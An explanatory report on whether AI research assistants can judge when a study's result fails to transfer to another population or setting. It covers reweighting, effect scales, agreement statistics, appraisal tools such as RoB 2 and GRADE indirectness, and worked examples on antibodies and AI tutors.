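# Can AI research assistants judge when a study's result fails to transfer?

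## What does it mean for a study's result to fail to transfer?

A study's result *transfers* when the effect it found holds, closely enough for the decision at hand, in the population and setting where someone wants to apply it (the *target*). External validity is the extent to which a study's findings hold for people and settings outside the study, while internal validity concerns whether the study gives the right answer for the people who took part. Randomisation and complete follow-up protect internal validity but do little for external validity. For example, a trial can measure an effect accurately among its participants and still mislead a doctor whose patients are twenty years older.

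The Physicians' Health Study tested whether aspirin reduced cardiovascular deaths among male American doctors. When its investigators published preliminary results in 1988, they noted that such deaths were extraordinarily rare among the participants. They also asked whether aspirin would help doctors who had been unwilling or ineligible to join, and American men who were not doctors. In *Transporting*, Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025) quote the passage as typical of its time, because the investigators described the problem in the discussion section but took the analysis no further. Statisticians have since worked out conditions under which researchers can calculate an answer.

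Most people learn about research findings through reviews rather than single studies. In a systematic review, reviewers fix a question in advance, search for every study that bears on it, discard those that do not fit, extract the data from the rest, appraise their quality and combine the results. A well-formed question has four parts, abbreviated to PICO: the population, the intervention, the comparator (what the intervention is compared with, such as a placebo or usual care) and the outcome. Setting also matters, though PICO leaves it out. A *mismatch* is a difference between the study and the target in any of these respects, and it is serious if it could change the effect enough to matter. The best-known structured tool for judging this is GRADE, a system for rating how certain a body of evidence is.

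An AI research assistant is a language-model system that carries out some or all of a reviewer's steps. One example is Elicit, whose product page, *AI for research & decision-making*, lists search over 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials, automated screening and data extraction, and written reports with sentence-level citations. By Elicit's own account, researchers report time savings of up to 80% on systematic reviews. *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) relays a similar estimate from a paper whose authors still want human oversight. Cochrane, the best-known producer of systematic reviews in health, and three other evidence organisations have jointly stated that reviewers who use AI stay responsible for the result.

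A person is supposed to check the assistant's work. If the assistant reports that a trial enrolled 412 people, the reader can open the paper and check the number. A claim that the trial's result applies to a nursing home in another country is harder to check, because the paper usually has no line that confirms or refutes it.

### A worked example

Take an invented treatment that prevents 10 events (heart attacks, say) per 100 people under 65 and 2 events per 100 people over 65. Age is then an *effect modifier*, a characteristic on which the size of the effect depends. Investigators run a flawless trial in which 80% of the participants are under 65. They find an average effect of

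0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 2 = 8.4 events prevented per 100 people.

This is the correct answer for the people in the trial. Now a health service wants to offer the treatment in a district where only 25% of the eligible patients are under 65. The treatment is the same and so is its effect at any given age, but the district can expect

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.0 events prevented per 100 people.

That is less than half of the published benefit, and no flaw in the trial explains the gap.

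Whether 4.0 is close enough to 8.4 depends on the decision. Suppose the treatment also causes a serious bleed in 5 of every 100 people, whatever their age, and that a bleed is about as bad as a heart attack. The treatment then does more good than harm in the trial population, where it prevents 8.4 heart attacks per 100 people, but more harm than good in the district, where it prevents 4.0. If bleeds were ten times rarer, the service would offer the treatment with either effect, so the result would transfer well enough for that decision. Health economists face the same problem when they use a trial's effect in a cost-effectiveness model of another population. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (Korf, Hunink and colleagues, 2026) lists differences in effect modifiers between source and target among the ways such a model can go wrong.

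The general formula averages the subgroup effects, using the target's proportions in place of the study's:

$$\tau_T = \sum_x p_T(x)\,\tau_S(x)$$

Here $\tau_S(x)$ is the effect the study found among people with characteristic $x$, and $p_T(x)$ is the share of such people in the target. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) note in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* that the procedure has several names, including standardisation and reweighting, and trace the idea to demographers of the 1930s.

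The sum takes one line with a single modifier, but ten modifiers create too many subgroups, so analysts usually weight individual participants instead to make the trial population resemble the target. In the example, each participant over 65 would count 3.75 times and each younger one about 0.31 times. The new estimate would therefore depend mostly on a fifth of the participants and be less precise than the trial's own.

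### The scale of the effect

The worked example counted events prevented per 100 people. This is a *risk difference*, the risk with treatment minus the risk without it. Trial reports often give a *risk ratio* instead, the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it. The choice of measure changes which characteristics count as effect modifiers.

Colnet and colleagues show this with real data on drugs for high blood pressure and the risk of stroke over five years. Without treatment, about 200 in 1,000 patients at moderate risk would have a stroke, compared with 15 in 1,000 at mild risk. The drugs multiply the risk by 0.6 in both groups, so there is no effect modification on the ratio scale. But they prevent 80 strokes per 1,000 patients at moderate risk and only 6 per 1,000 at mild risk. The average across the trial data was 45 strokes prevented per 1,000 patients, but a clinic where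 nine in ten patients were at mild risk could expect to prevent about 13.

Whether baseline risk modifies the effect therefore depends on the scale used to measure the effect. A reviewer who says that the blood pressure result applies to low-risk patients is right about the risk ratio but badly wrong about how many strokes a clinic will prevent. Doctors often deal with this by applying a trial's risk ratio to their own patient's baseline risk, which works if the ratio is constant across baseline risks.

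The scale also determines whether an effect can be averaged using population shares. This works for the risk difference but not for the *number needed to treat*, which is how many people must take a treatment for one to benefit. In the invented example, that number is 10 for younger people and 50 for older ones. Averaging the two with the district's proportions gives 40, but the true figure for the district is 25 (100 divided by 4.0). With odds ratios, the figure for a whole population can even fall outside the range of the figures for its subgroups. Colnet and colleagues reproduce a constructed population in which the odds ratio is about 0.17 for both women and men, but 0.26 for everyone together. An assistant that reweights whatever number it finds in an abstract will therefore sometimes get a wrong result.

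### What has to be true for the calculation to work

*Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (Zou, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) sets out five assumptions. Three make the trial internally valid, and a well-designed randomised trial meets them. The other two concern extending the trial's findings to the target population.

The more demanding of the two is that people in the trial and people in the target would respond alike once the analyst has accounted for the measured characteristics. In practice, this requires someone to have measured every important effect modifier. Suppose the invented treatment's effect on older people depends on frailty: it prevents 4 events per 100 among robust people over 65 and causes 4 per 100 among frail ones. Three quarters of the trial's older participants were robust, which gives the reported average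 of 2. In the district, three quarters of the older patients are frail, so their average effect is −2, and the treatment would prevent 1.0 event per 100 people across the whole district instead of 4.0. If the investigators never recorded frailty, the trial data would not reveal the mistake. Zou and colleagues likewise describe their own assumption as strong and generally impossible to verify from the data.

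Zou and colleagues' remaining assumption is overlap, which means that every kind of person in the target population must have had some chance of being in the trial. If the trial excluded people over 85, it has no subgroup effect to reweight for that age group, and any figure for them is an extrapolation. Webster-Clark and colleagues point out that it does no harm if the trial also enrolled kinds of people who aren't in the target population.

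Webster-Clark and colleagues add the condition that the treatment must be the same in both places, which may not hold when the settings differ. According to *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a primer for mental health researchers, trial staff often deliver treatments in a highly standardised way, under tight control, while providers in routine care may have much less time and money. Staffing can modify an effect just as age can. But if every site in a trial had plenty of therapists, the trial has no data from understaffed sites, and reweighting the patients cannot make up for that.

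When a result fails to transfer, the benefit in the target population may be larger than in the study. Zou and colleagues applied their method to a trial of depression care for 150 people who had recently had a heart attack or a related condition. They used electronic health records to estimate the effect in two much broader groups of American patients, and the estimated benefit was larger in both groups than in the trial.

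### Generalising and transporting

Applying a study's result to a target population that contains the study's participants is what epidemiologists call *generalising*. They call it *transporting* if the target lies at least partly outside the population from which the study drew its participants. The aspirin investigators asked whether their result applied to all male American doctors, which is a question of generalising because that population includes the trial's participants. They also asked whether it applied to American men who are not doctors, which is a question of transporting because the trial recruited only doctors.

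The calculation is much the same for generalising and transporting, but the reasoning behind it differs. When generalising, one asks why some members of the population ended up in the study and others did not, and the eligibility criteria and refusal rates often provide the answer. When transporting, one compares two populations that may differ in ways nobody wrote down. Webster-Clark and colleagues mention that researchers disagree about which term fits a study in Georgia whose result someone wants to apply to the whole United States, so the boundary is less firm than the definitions imply. This report uses "transfer" for both. Most questions that people put to a research assistant probably concern transporting, since users ask about their own patients or town, and the trial took place somewhere else.

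### Four tasks

Judging whether a study's result transfers takes four steps. A person or model has to notice a difference between the study and the target, know whether that difference changes the effect, estimate by how much, and say so in the conclusion. These steps call for different kinds of knowledge, and it is possible to do one well and the next badly.

A case from Webster-Clark and colleagues shows all four. They started with a trial that compared two chemotherapy regimens after breast cancer surgery in patients enrolled between 2002 and 2010. They then asked what its result implied for 46,739 women in a national registry diagnosed between 2018 and 2022.

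Noticing that a study's participants differ from the target population mostly takes reading and comparing. In the trial, 25.6% of the women were 60 or older, compared with 60.1% in the registry. Tumours without hormone receptors made up 32.2% of cases in the trial and 10.8% in the registry. Tumour size hardly differed. Anyone with both tables can see this, but users rarely give a research assistant the table for the target population, so the assistant must work out what that population looks like from a sentence or two.

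An analyst needs knowledge of the subject to tell whether a difference between two populations modifies the effect. Populations differ in countless ways, and most of the differences don't affect whether a result transfers. For a risk difference, the analyst need only adjust for characteristics that modify it and are distributed differently in the two populations. But analysts cannot identify the modifiers from the usual causal diagrams alone, and the knowledge they would need may not exist. In the breast cancer case, the analysts adjusted for every characteristic that was associated with the outcome and available in both datasets, without trying to pick out the modifiers.

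To estimate the size of the change, you need data or a very good prior. In the trial, six-year mortality was 1.3 percentage points higher on paclitaxel than on the older combination regimen. Weighting the trial to resemble the registry raised the gap to 2.4 points, and predicting outcomes for each woman in the registry instead gave 2.6. Both methods roughly doubled the central estimate, but all three confidence intervals included zero.

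The last task is to state the conclusion, which here would be that the gap may well be wider among today's patients and that the data cannot rule out there being no gap. This task is easy to fail. An assistant might record in a table that most participants were under 65 and then tell a geriatrician, without qualification, that the treatment prevents 8.4 events per 100 people. The geriatrician is no better off for the assistant having noticed the age difference, because the conclusion doesn't reflect it. The opposite failure is to attach a warning to everything. An assistant that lists every difference between the study and the target will never miss a serious one, but it leaves the reader to decide which ones matter, and that is the part that needs expertise.

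### Accuracy, kappa and AC1

Researchers usually test such judgements by comparing a model's ratings with people's ratings. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of items on which the two match. Accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, as we should expect here because reviewers pick studies that roughly fit their question.

Suppose that human experts have rated 100 studies, and that 90 of the ratings are "no serious mismatch". A model that gives this answer every time, without reading anything, is 90% accurate. Cohen's kappa is meant to expose it. Kappa compares the observed agreement $a$ with the agreement $e$ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of each answer:

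$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}$$

The model gives the common answer 100% of the time and the experts give it 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1. For values in between, many papers use labels from the statisticians Landis and Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate", and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". Landis and Koch conceded that the cut-offs were arbitrary.

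Kappa is known to be very low sometimes on lopsided data, even when two raters agree on nearly everything. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), for example, two annotators agreed on most items, yet kappa fell to 0.000 on some subsets because one of them had chosen the dominant label every time. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed an alternative called AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of one answer across the two raters. Gwet reasons that raters guess only on some items, and his formula estimates fewer guesses when the ratings are more lopsided.

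Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 in all cases, based on how three people classified 57 trials. On whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, agreement was 0.842, kappa 0.042 and AC1 0.881. Zec and colleagues treat the low kappa as an artefact. But one rater found no community trials, while the others found four and six, so the raters disagreed about the rare category, and the low kappa arguably reflected that disagreement.

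Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, make this objection in general terms. They show that AC1 can be close to 1 even when two sets of ratings have no statistical association. In their example, two raters each give the common answer 90% of the time and agree as little as those rates allow, yet AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. They also warn against applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1, because AC1 tends to be much higher than kappa.

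In the example of 100 invented ratings, a second model finds 5 of the 10 serious mismatches and raises 5 false alarms.

| | Always answers "no serious mismatch" | Finds half of the serious mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| Serious mismatches found (of 10) | 0 | 5 |
| False alarms (of 90) | 0 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.44 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Accuracy does not distinguish the two models, and the useless one scores slightly higher on AC1. Kappa is the best of the three measures for evaluating judgements of transfer, because the rare answer is the one that matters. But kappa is unreliable when there are few serious mismatches. For example, Zec and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.042, whose 95% confidence interval ran from −1 to 1. The number of serious mismatches found and missed is often more informative than any of these measures.

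## How do appraisal tools ask whether a mismatch matters?

Reviewers usually appraise studies with structured tools, which break a large judgement into smaller ones. Some of the most widely used tools leave transfer out, and the others handle it in different ways.

| Tool | What reviewers use it on | Where transfer enters |
|---|---|---|
| RoB 2 | Randomised trials | Nowhere |
| ROBINS-I | Non-randomised studies of treatments | Nowhere |
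| QUADAS-2 | Studies of diagnostic tests | A separate rating of applicability |
| PROBAST | Prediction models | A separate rating of applicability |
| PRECIS-2 | The design of a trial | Nine scores for closeness to ordinary practice |
| GRADE | All the evidence on one outcome | Indirectness, one of five reasons to lower certainty |

### Tools that cover only bias

RoB 2 is Cochrane's tool for judging *risk of bias* in randomised trials, meaning how far flaws in a trial's design or conduct may have distorted its result. Reviewers assess five domains: randomisation, deviations from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. In each domain they answer *signalling questions*, which are narrow and factual. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 versus the original RoB* gives the example of whether the allocation sequence was random.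 An algorithm converts the answers into "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". According to *Add-On Pharmacotherapy in Schizophrenia*, a systematic review that used the tool, the overall rating is high risk if any domain is, and low risk only if every domain is.

None of these questions is about the reader's own patients. The flawless invented trial described earlier would be rated "low risk" in all five domains, even though its result was badly misleading for the older district.

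ROBINS-I does the same job for studies without randomisation. It has seven domains, and the extra ones deal with problems that randomisation would have prevented, such as healthier people being more likely to choose the treatment. Reviewers imagine a randomised trial that would have answered the study's question, then look for ways the real study fell short of it. The developers call this the "target trial", a confusing name because it has nothing to do with the target population. On the form, *ROBINS-I tool* (2016), reviewers describe a target trial "specific to the study", so they are comparing the study with a better version of the same study. A second version, *ROBINS-I V2* (2024), added algorithms like those in RoB 2 but still covers only the bias in one specific result.

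It makes sense to keep transfer out of these tools because risk of bias depends only on the study, so one careful rating can serve every reader, whereas transfer also depends on the target, so someone has to judge it afresh for each one. But "low risk of bias" can sound like a general endorsement. If a doctor asks whether a trial is a good guide for her patients and an assistant replies that the risk of bias is low, it hasn't told her whether the result applies to them.

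### Tools that rate applicability separately

QUADAS-2 is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, in which investigators compare a test's results with the best available way to establish who has the disease. Reviewers rate the risk of bias in four domains: how the investigators selected patients, how they ran the test, how they established the true diagnosis, and whether the study's flow and timing distorted the comparison. They then rate *applicability*, the match between the study and the review question, for the patients, the test and the diagnosis.

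Suppose investigators evaluate a blood test for heart failure on hospital inpatients, most of whom have advanced disease. They enrol every eligible patient and interpret the test without knowing the diagnosis. A reviewer asking about breathless people who visit a family doctor should rate the risk of bias as low and the concern about applicability as high, since the test will probably miss more cases when the disease is mild. A second reviewer asking about inpatients should rate both as low.

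PROBAST works similarly for prediction models, such as a formula that estimates someone's ten-year risk of a heart attack. It has four domains, and reviewers rate applicability for participants, predictors and outcome but not for analysis. A model that requires a laboratory measurement may be useless in a clinic without a laboratory, even if its developers analysed their data well.

PROBAST and QUADAS-2 give reviewers much less help with applicability than with bias. PROBAST has twenty signalling questions about bias and none about applicability, and QUADAS-2 also has signalling questions only for bias. For applicability, reviewers see a short prompt for each domain, asking in effect whether the patients match the review question, and then choose "low", "high" or "unclear" concern. Neither form helps a reviewer, or a language model that follows it, decide which differences matter.

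### PRECIS-2 and ordinary practice

Investigators use PRECIS-2 mainly when designing a trial. O'Brien and Weinfurt explain in *Pragmatic Elements* that trials lie on a continuum. An *explanatory* trial tests whether a treatment can work under tightly controlled conditions in carefully selected people, while a *pragmatic* trial tests whether it does work in settings like those where doctors will use it. Most trials fall between the two.

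Investigators score nine features from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic): eligibility, recruitment, setting, the staff and resources needed to deliver the treatment, how much freedom staff have in delivering it, how hard they push participants to adhere to it, the intensity of follow-up, whether the main outcome matters to participants, and whether the analysis includes everyone. A trial can score 5 on eligibility and 1 on follow-up. O'Brien and Weinfurt stress that neither end of the scale is better in itself.

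PICO misses several of these features, especially the setting and the resources. But the scores measure how far a trial is from ordinary care, and ordinary care differs from place to place. A trial in well-staffed American clinics can score 5 for setting and still be a poor guide to a rural clinic with one nurse. The scores also don't show whether a feature modifies the effect. If a drug works equally well however often patients see a doctor, a score of 1 for follow-up is no reason to doubt that the result transfers.

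### Indirectness in GRADE

GRADE comes closest to assessing whether a mismatch matters. Its users rate the certainty of a whole body of evidence, one outcome at a time, as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, but raters can lower it for risk of bias, inconsistency (the studies disagree), imprecision (the estimate is too uncertain) or publication bias (unwelcome results may have gone unpublished). They can also lower it for *indirectness*, which means that the studies differ seriously from the target question. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) explains how to judge indirectness in a simplified version of the system.

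Raters first specify the *target PICO*, the PICO of the question they want to answer. They then compare each element with the study as the investigators carried it out, which may differ from what they had planned. For example, investigators may have wanted a varied group of patients but enrolled only low-risk ones, or expected most participants to take the drug but found that half stopped.

For each substantial difference, raters ask how likely the size of the effect is to differ substantially too. Guyatt and colleagues offer a starting point for each element.

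| Element | Example of a mismatch | Likelihood of lowering certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Trials in adults, target is children | Low |
| Intervention | Many participants stopped taking the drug | Intermediate |
| Comparator | Placebo, though an effective treatment exists | Substantial |
| Outcome | Trials measured bone density, patients care about fractures | High |

Finally, they decide whether to leave the certainty unchanged or lower it by one or two levels. Lowering it by two is most often appropriate when the trials measured only a *surrogate*, a measure, such as bone density, that stands in for the outcome patients care about.

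The low figure for population is consistent with Guyatt and colleagues' argument that real differences in effect between kinds of patient are uncommon. They say raters usually shouldn't lower certainty just because the participants were younger or had a different ethnic background. An assistant that treats every difference in age as a serious mismatch would therefore be wrong by GRADE's standards.

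This argument needs caution for two reasons. First, it concerns relative effects, such as risk ratios. A rater could be right not to lower certainty for the blood pressure drugs described earlier, for example, and a clinic could still badly misjudge their absolute benefit. Second, most trials are too small to detect any but large differences between subgroups, so a lack of confirmed differences is weaker evidence than it looks.

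The direction of the likely change matters as well as its size. In trials of two kidney cancer drugs, patients whose disease progressed on interferon-alfa could then receive sunitinib or related drugs. That is a mismatch for anyone who wants to compare the drugs without switching. But patients who started on the newer drugs still did better, and the gap would presumably have been wider if nobody had switched. Guyatt and colleagues conclude that there is no need to lower the certainty that sunitinib is superior.

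The same trial can also be direct evidence for one question and indirect evidence for another. In a trial of the antidepressant nortriptyline as an aid to quitting smoking, 11% of the nortriptyline group and 9% of the placebo group had stopped smoking after a year. Four weeks after the quit date, only 59% and 56% were still taking their pills. The trial is indirect evidence for a smoker who intends to take every pill, because she wants to know the effect of nortriptyline when people actually take it. A health service that expects its patients to stop taking the pills at a similar rate can treat the trial as direct evidence.

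### The antibody example

Casirivimab with imdevimab, and sotrovimab on its own, are antibody treatments that bind to the spike protein of the virus that causes covid-19. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that they reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. After the omicron variant and its descendants became dominant, a guideline panel had to decide what those trials meant for patients infected with the new variants.

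The antibodies and the outcome were the same as before, but the population had changed because patients now had a different variant of the virus. The default assumption in GRADE is that a difference in population seldom matters, but here the panel knew how the antibodies worked and that omicron's spike protein had changed. In laboratory tests the antibodies neutralised the new variants much less well, and there were no trials in patients with those variants. The panel judged the original trials to be only very indirect evidence, concluded that the antibodies were very unlikely to work, and made a strong recommendation against them.

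The original trial reports contained no errors, but the investigators wrote them before omicron existed, so even a careful reader could not have reached this conclusion from them.

### Why the study report is not enough

A reviewer can answer most of the signalling questions in RoB 2 from the trial report and its protocol. If the report doesn't describe how the investigators generated the allocation sequence, the reviewer can record "no information". To rate indirectness, the reviewer can use the report's description of the people in the study, but has to get a description of the target population from somewhere else, and then needs to know whether the differences between the two groups change the effect.

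If trials have enrolled both younger and older people, reviewers can compare the effects to see whether age matters, and GRADE treats any disagreement as possible inconsistency. Indirectness arises when nearly all the evidence comes from one age group. Guyatt and colleagues say that raters must then reason from mechanisms, using basic research or similar conditions, and they call this less secure.

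What raters need to know depends on the element. For a comparator, they have to know what the best available treatment was when the trial began. Guyatt and colleagues cite an analysis of 49 American trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Seven of those trials began enrolling patients into a control group after another trial had shown a different regimen to be better. A reader would have to know about the other trial to see the problem. For a surrogate outcome, raters need the track record of earlier drugs that improved the surrogate. For a surgical or psychological treatment, they need to know how skilled the providers are in the target setting, which may not be written down anywhere.

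A language model may have an advantage here, since it was trained on far more of the medical literature than any single rater has read. But it has to recall the relevant fact without a cue, because the study report will not contain one. It can use local facts, such as how many therapists a clinic employs, only if the user provides them.

Indirectness comes up less often in systematic reviews than in guidelines, because reviewers can set eligibility criteria that exclude studies that don't match their question. Guideline panels have to answer the questions that doctors and patients bring them, using whatever evidence exists. Someone who asks a research assistant about their own town is usually in the same position as a panel, with a fixed question and only the existing evidence to answer it.

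### A worked case: AI tutors in Sierra Leone and Tennessee

Education has no equivalent tool as widely used as GRADE, but the same procedure works there. Suppose that in June 2026 a school official in Tennessee wanted to know how an AI tutor would affect students in remedial maths sessions, and that the best available evidence was Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). It reports a randomised trial in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, in which teachers built some of their maths lessons around Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations (SD), enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

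Two months later, the official could have checked the answer against *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), which reported a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students in some grades used Khan Academy, a maths practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Their scores rose by only about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year.

| | Evidence: Sierra Leone | Target: Tennessee | Could it explain a smaller effect in Tennessee? |
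|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Ordinary classes in grades 7 and 8, students aged 13 or over | Students in grades 6 to 8 who were behind in maths | Possibly |
| Intervention | Teacher-led lessons with students working in pairs on Gemini, about 15 hours over nine weeks | Individual exercises with Khanmigo one click away, about 30 minutes of practice a week | Yes, a strong candidate |
| Comparator | Standard maths lessons | Small-group remedial teaching, with other maths software in 14 of the 18 schools | Yes |
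| Outcome | A test matched to the curriculum, half of it on topics taught during the trial | A standardised test that the district gives every term | Probably |
| Setting | Qualified teachers are scarce; the trial placed a monitor in every school | Ordinary public schools, which often shortened or cancelled sessions | Possibly |

**Population.** In Sierra Leone, the effect was 0.195 SD larger for each additional SD of prior maths skill. The Tennessee students started about two thirds of an SD below the average for their grade. If the effect depends on a student's standing among classmates, the Sierra Leone figures predict an effect of about 0.13 SD for them. But if it depends on absolute skill, the predicted effect could be larger instead, since a struggling student in Tennessee may know more maths than an average one in Port Loko District. We can't tell from the Sierra Leone report which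 is right. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found no clear sign that prior achievement changed the effect, though their data could rule out only large differences.

**Intervention.** Students spent roughly similar amounts of time on the software, averaging about 11 hours in the second year among those assigned to the Tennessee programme and 15 in Sierra Leone. At Sierra Leone's rate of 0.016 SD per hour, 11 hours would have produced about 0.18 SD, but the second-year effect in Tennessee was 0.084 SD. How students used the time differed much more. Teachers in Sierra Leone wrote opening prompts, put students in pairs and led a class discussion afterwards. In Tennessee, the median student sent Khanmigo a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and few messages contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble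 those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

The same problem arose with nortriptyline. The Sierra Leone trial is a poor match if the official wants to know what happens when a district provides a tutor and leaves students to use it, but a closer match if the official plans to have teachers build lessons around the tutor.

The comparator matters because a tutor has less to add where students already get more individual attention. Tennessee's control students already had remedial teaching in groups of about four to eight, often with adaptive software, while the Sierra Leone trial enrolled an average of 37 students per classroom. The outcome measure matters too, because tests that stick closely to what teachers have just taught tend to show larger effects than broad standardised tests.

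A GRADE rater with only the Sierra Leone report could reasonably lower certainty by one level for indirectness, mainly because the intervention and comparator differed from those in Tennessee. The rater might lower it another level for imprecision, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.027 to 0.488 SD. That would leave low certainty that an AI tutor would help much in Tennessee, a reasonable judgement in June 2026. However, the important rows of the table are much easier to pick out once the Tennessee result is known, so a fair test of a rater or a model would have to hide that result.

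Chance could also account for some or all of the gap. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the two effects differ by 0.20 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.44.

The tutors, Gemini and Khanmigo, also differed, so the comparison is not a clean test of transfer. Their designers made different choices about when the tutor intervenes. A clean test would use the same tutor in the same way in both places. Google is running trials of Guided Learning in several countries, which should come closer to that.

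### When the evidence itself is in doubt

A third result was negative. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomised 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Students of one group of instructors got access to a study assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on their course materials. Access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD among sections of the same course and by 0.29 SD across all courses, though the second estimate was not significant at the 5% level.

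This result can't yet be added to the table as evidence that AI tutors help in Sierra Leone and do harm in American universities. Palmer (2026) reported in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that only about 15% of the students with access used the assistant. If the whole effect came from those students, each of them would have lost about 1.9 SD, which is hard to believe. Bartanen (2026) argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that such low use should have produced an effect close to zero and that the large negative one lacks face validity. Access could have done harm by some other route, for example by changing how instructors taught. Until someone shows that it did, the result's internal validity is in doubt, and that doubt has to be resolved before asking whether the result transfers.

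*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found an effect in the opposite direction. AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes raised scores by 0.32 SD (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. A rater who compared only the populations would expect similar results, because both trials studied university students. The instructors' role is one plausible reason for the difference, since only two of the Maryland instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying it. The outcomes also differed, because the Maryland trial measured final grades, which can include homework and participation as well as exams.

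## What can a model's judgement be checked against?

Researchers score a model's judgement by comparing it with a *reference standard*, an answer they treat as correct. They cannot look up in the trial report whether its result transfers, so they have to ask people to judge or wait for a study in the target setting.

| Reference standard | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | The model reached the same answer as one competent person | Whether another expert would agree |
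| A consensus of several raters | The model follows the rules those raters settled on | Whether the rules are right |
| A published Cochrane rating | The model reproduces a rating from a real review | Whether the reviewers made a mistake or had other information |
| A later result in the target setting | The model's prediction came true | Whether it came true by luck |

A model's score depends on the standard it is checked against. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet apply the RoB 2 tool to 40 trials. Averaged across the tool's domains, its ratings matched those in published Cochrane reviews 65.2% of the time and the consensus of three reviewers trained for the study 74.2% of the time.

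The Cochrane reviewers and the trained reviewers had followed different rules. Some Cochrane reviewers assumed that a trial had concealed its allocation because an experienced team ran it, whereas the trained reviewers went only by the text of the article. Huang and colleagues had also refined the model's prompt on six other trials, using the trained reviewers' answers as the benchmark. We would therefore expect the model to agree better with those reviewers, and the higher figure doesn't show that they were right. When judging how investigators measured the outcome, the model matched Cochrane in only 67.5% of trials, the same share as the trained reviewers.

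### How far people agree about bias

Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, asked four raters to apply the tool independently to 70 trials. The raters' agreement on the overall rating, measured by kappa, was 0.16. Kappa for individual domains ranged from 0.04, for one version of the questions about deviations from the intended treatment, to 0.45, for randomisation. The raters had substantial expertise in systematic reviews, but poor knowledge of the trials' subject matter was one of their main difficulties.

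Shared instructions help raters agree. In *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022) had four raters assess trials of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a practice round on five trials, their agreement (kappa) was −0.15. The team spent about 40 hours on the practice round and on writing instructions for answering the signalling questions in that review. Kappa then rose to 0.11 on the first five trials and 0.42 on the other 11. The raters had agreed on conventions, and another team might have agreed on different ones. A model given the same instructions would presumably match these raters better too, but it wouldn't necessarily detect bias any better.

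Published Cochrane ratings of the same trial also differ. *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) covers 78 trials that appeared in more than one Cochrane review on high blood pressure, all rated with the predecessor of RoB 2. Different review teams gave the same rating in 94.9% of cases for blinding of outcome assessment, but in only 23.5% for how the investigators generated the random sequence. Teams disagreed most often because they had extracted different information from the same trial. The 23.5% figure may be unusually low, since Yao and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,604 trials in which agreement on that item was 81%.

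Even when reviewers agree on a rating, it may not follow the guidance they were given. *Risk of bias judgments for random sequence generation in Cochrane systematic reviews* compares the ratings of 10,103 trials with Cochrane's handbook and finds that about 12% did not follow it. A model that followed the handbook perfectly would therefore match about 88% of the published ratings on this item, which is one of the most factual in the tool.

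### How far people agree about applicability

Reviewers agree even less on the questions closest to transfer. Willis, Shiely and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective use of the Pragmatic-Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary-2 trial design tool*, chose 30 trials at random from those that cited PRECIS-2. Two pairs of trained reviewers, each made up of a clinician and a methodologist, scored every trial separately and then agreed on a score within the pair. The highest kappas within pairs were 0.33 for follow-up and 0.32 for analysis. Agreement between the two pairs' consensus scores was similarly low, so discussion within the pairs had not brought their scores closer together.

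When Willis and colleagues counted scores within one point of each other as a match, agreement exceeded 70% in eight of the nine domains. Raters could reach that level while knowing little about the trials. Two raters who picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would match 52% of the time. If both knew only that the trials were fairly pragmatic and picked at random from 3, 4 and 5, they would match 78% of the time.

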